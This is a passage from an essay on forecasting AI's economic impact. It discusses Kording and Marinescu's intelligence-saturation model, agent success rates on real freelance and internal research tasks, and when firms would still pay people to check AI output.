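All these calculations assume that the gain keeps growing as the tool improves. Kording and Marinescu argue that it levels off, which they call "intelligence saturation". They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector. A restaurant, for example, needs both a recipe and a cook, and a better recipe can't make up for not having a cook.

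In their model, total output is

Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where P is physical output, I is the output of intelligence work, and τ sets how much the physical side matters. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 1/(1 − ρ). When it is below 1, ρ is negative, so as I grows without limit its term shrinks to zero and Y approaches a fixed multiple of P.

The height of that ceiling depends on the elasticity. The table assumes that P stays fixed and that the physical sector earns half of all income at the start.

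| Growth in intelligence output | Total output, elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.6 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 times | 1.36 times | 1.46 times |
| 10 times | 1.34 times | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.35 times | 2.6 times | 30 times |
| Unlimited | 1.35 times | 2.8 times | Unlimited |

Kording and Marinescu assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between physical and intelligence work. No one has measured this elasticity, so they borrow the figure for machines and workers in US manufacturing, treating machines as similar to physical work and workers as similar to intelligence work. Even with that figure, the effect can be large before it saturates. An economy that reached the 2.8-fold ceiling in ten years would have grown by 11% a year. The argument is strong against predictions of unlimited growth, but it gives little support to a forecast of 0.7%.

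Kording and Marinescu also cite evidence that the levelling-off is already visible. Research productivity has fallen for decades despite more scientists and faster computers, and Danish chatbot users saved only about 3% of their time. The Danish result is weak support, because savings could be just as small in an economy far from saturation if users ignored good answers or had little time to save on short tasks.

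The best argument against the model is that physical output won't stay fixed. If poor control software is the main thing holding robots back, better AI would enlarge the physical sector too, and the bottleneck would loosen as intelligence grew. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* reports that most accounts of an intelligence explosion assume something like this, but that none of them specify which problems AI would have to solve. It argues that robotics isn't only an intelligence problem. Price trends suggest the same. The price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, or roughly 5% a year, while the price of a given AI task has been halving about every six months.

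Work can also move from one sector to the other, as when a video consultation replaces a visit to the doctor or simulated crash tests replace some of the real ones. Kording and Marinescu accept that anyone who expects explosive growth has to assume high substitutability, or technology that keeps turning physical tasks into virtual ones. Uplift trials can't test these assumptions, because almost all of them study desk work.

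### Work with nobody at the desk

A larger limitation of uplift trials is that they measure how well people perform with a model, so they provide little evidence about work that AI does alone, where recent progress has been fastest.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in that first test scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

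OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, examines how agents perform inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would already choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

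The time equation for short tasks shows how such success rates could affect output. Suppose a project takes ten hours by hand, and specifying it for the agent and checking the result take an hour in total. The firm gives every project to an agent first, and a person redoes the failed ones from scratch.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time per project | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10.75 hours | 0.93 |
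| 21% | 8.9 hours | 1.12 |
| 41.3% | 6.9 hours | 1.46 |
| 80% | 3 hours | 3.3 |

At 2.5% the firm would lose time by handing the projects over to agents, so it doesn't, and its accounts don't change. Handing them over becomes worthwhile at 10%, and beyond that each better agent adds more to output than the one before. A forecaster with only the 2025 trials would have no warning of these gains.

On Merali's office tasks, the strongest models did much better alone than the people using them did. A firm that sent out the model's own answers would have produced better work with almost no human time. Once a firm can do that, the flat curve for assisted people can't be used to predict its output, because people are no longer doing the task.

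Agents also undermine the assumption that AI costs almost nothing. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, more than most professionals earn in a day. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. A forecast for autonomous work has to subtract this cost from the savings in wages.

### Why people may stay

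An agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time fails on the majority of projects, and it doesn't reliably know which. Let c be the time a check takes, p the agent's success rate, and D the damage when a bad result reaches the client, in hours of work and beyond the time to redo it. If the check always catches a bad result, the check pays as long as

D > c / (1 − p)

If a check takes half an hour and the AI succeeds 41.3% of the time, checking is worthwhile when an error would do more than 51 minutes of damage, so almost any firm would check. That threshold rises to 10 hours at a 95% success rate and 50 hours at 99%. Firms might then send out routine translations and internal summaries unread. Banks would still check payments and hospitals would still check prescriptions, because one error can do far more than 50 hours of damage and the person who signs is liable for it. But the diagnostic trials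 found that real reviewers miss errors and reject right answers, so checking is worth less than the formula implies.

Partial automation can also make the remaining work harder. Philip Trammell, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity*, gives the example of a programmer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing code and half debugging it. AI takes over the writing, but people debug code faster if they wrote it themselves. If debugging the model's code takes eight hours instead of four, AI has saved no time. A later model that also does the debugging saves the whole day. By this argument, early trials understate the effect of later models, because most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last part of the job.

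AI may take a long time to take over the last part of many jobs. A home inspector can have AI write the report but still has to drive to the house, and Anthropic found almost no use of Claude for supervising other engineers or keeping order in a classroom. Even inside OpenAI, where staff want the agents to work, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research, according to Udinmwen.

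Firms are likely to remove people from some kinds of work years before others. An average success rate doesn't show this difference. If agents did 41% of a firm's projects perfectly and failed at the rest, and the firm knew in advance which were which, it would save 41% of the hours without any checking. If every project had the same 41% chance of success, somebody would have to check them all.

### Matching the measurement to the forecast

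| Forecast | Most useful measurement |
|---|---|
| Output over the next year or two in jobs where a person has to sign off | Trials that give people an old or a new model, on a normal mix of tasks |
| Output of work that firms can hand over whole | The success rate of AI alone on real paid projects, with the time to specify and check them and the cost of running the agent |
| National productivity in ten years | Uplift in value, with a stated elasticity and rate of adoption |
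| The pace of AI research | How fast the models improve, with the supply of computing power counted separately |

Counts of code or documents are not enough on their own for any of these forecasts. Kwa had to assume a lot to convert an eightfold increase in code into a two- or threefold increase in research. Company accounts can help check a national forecast, but the early years may look worse than they are while firms are still reorganizing, as in the J-curve.

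The first two rows of the table show different results for the same job, so a forecaster has to decide when each kind of work will move from one to the other. This happens roughly when AI alone does as well as a person with AI and D is below c / (1 − p). Researchers can now estimate p for many tasks, and could measure how long the checks take in an ordinary trial. They have hardly begun to measure D, which a firm could estimate from its own records of refunds, complaints and rework.
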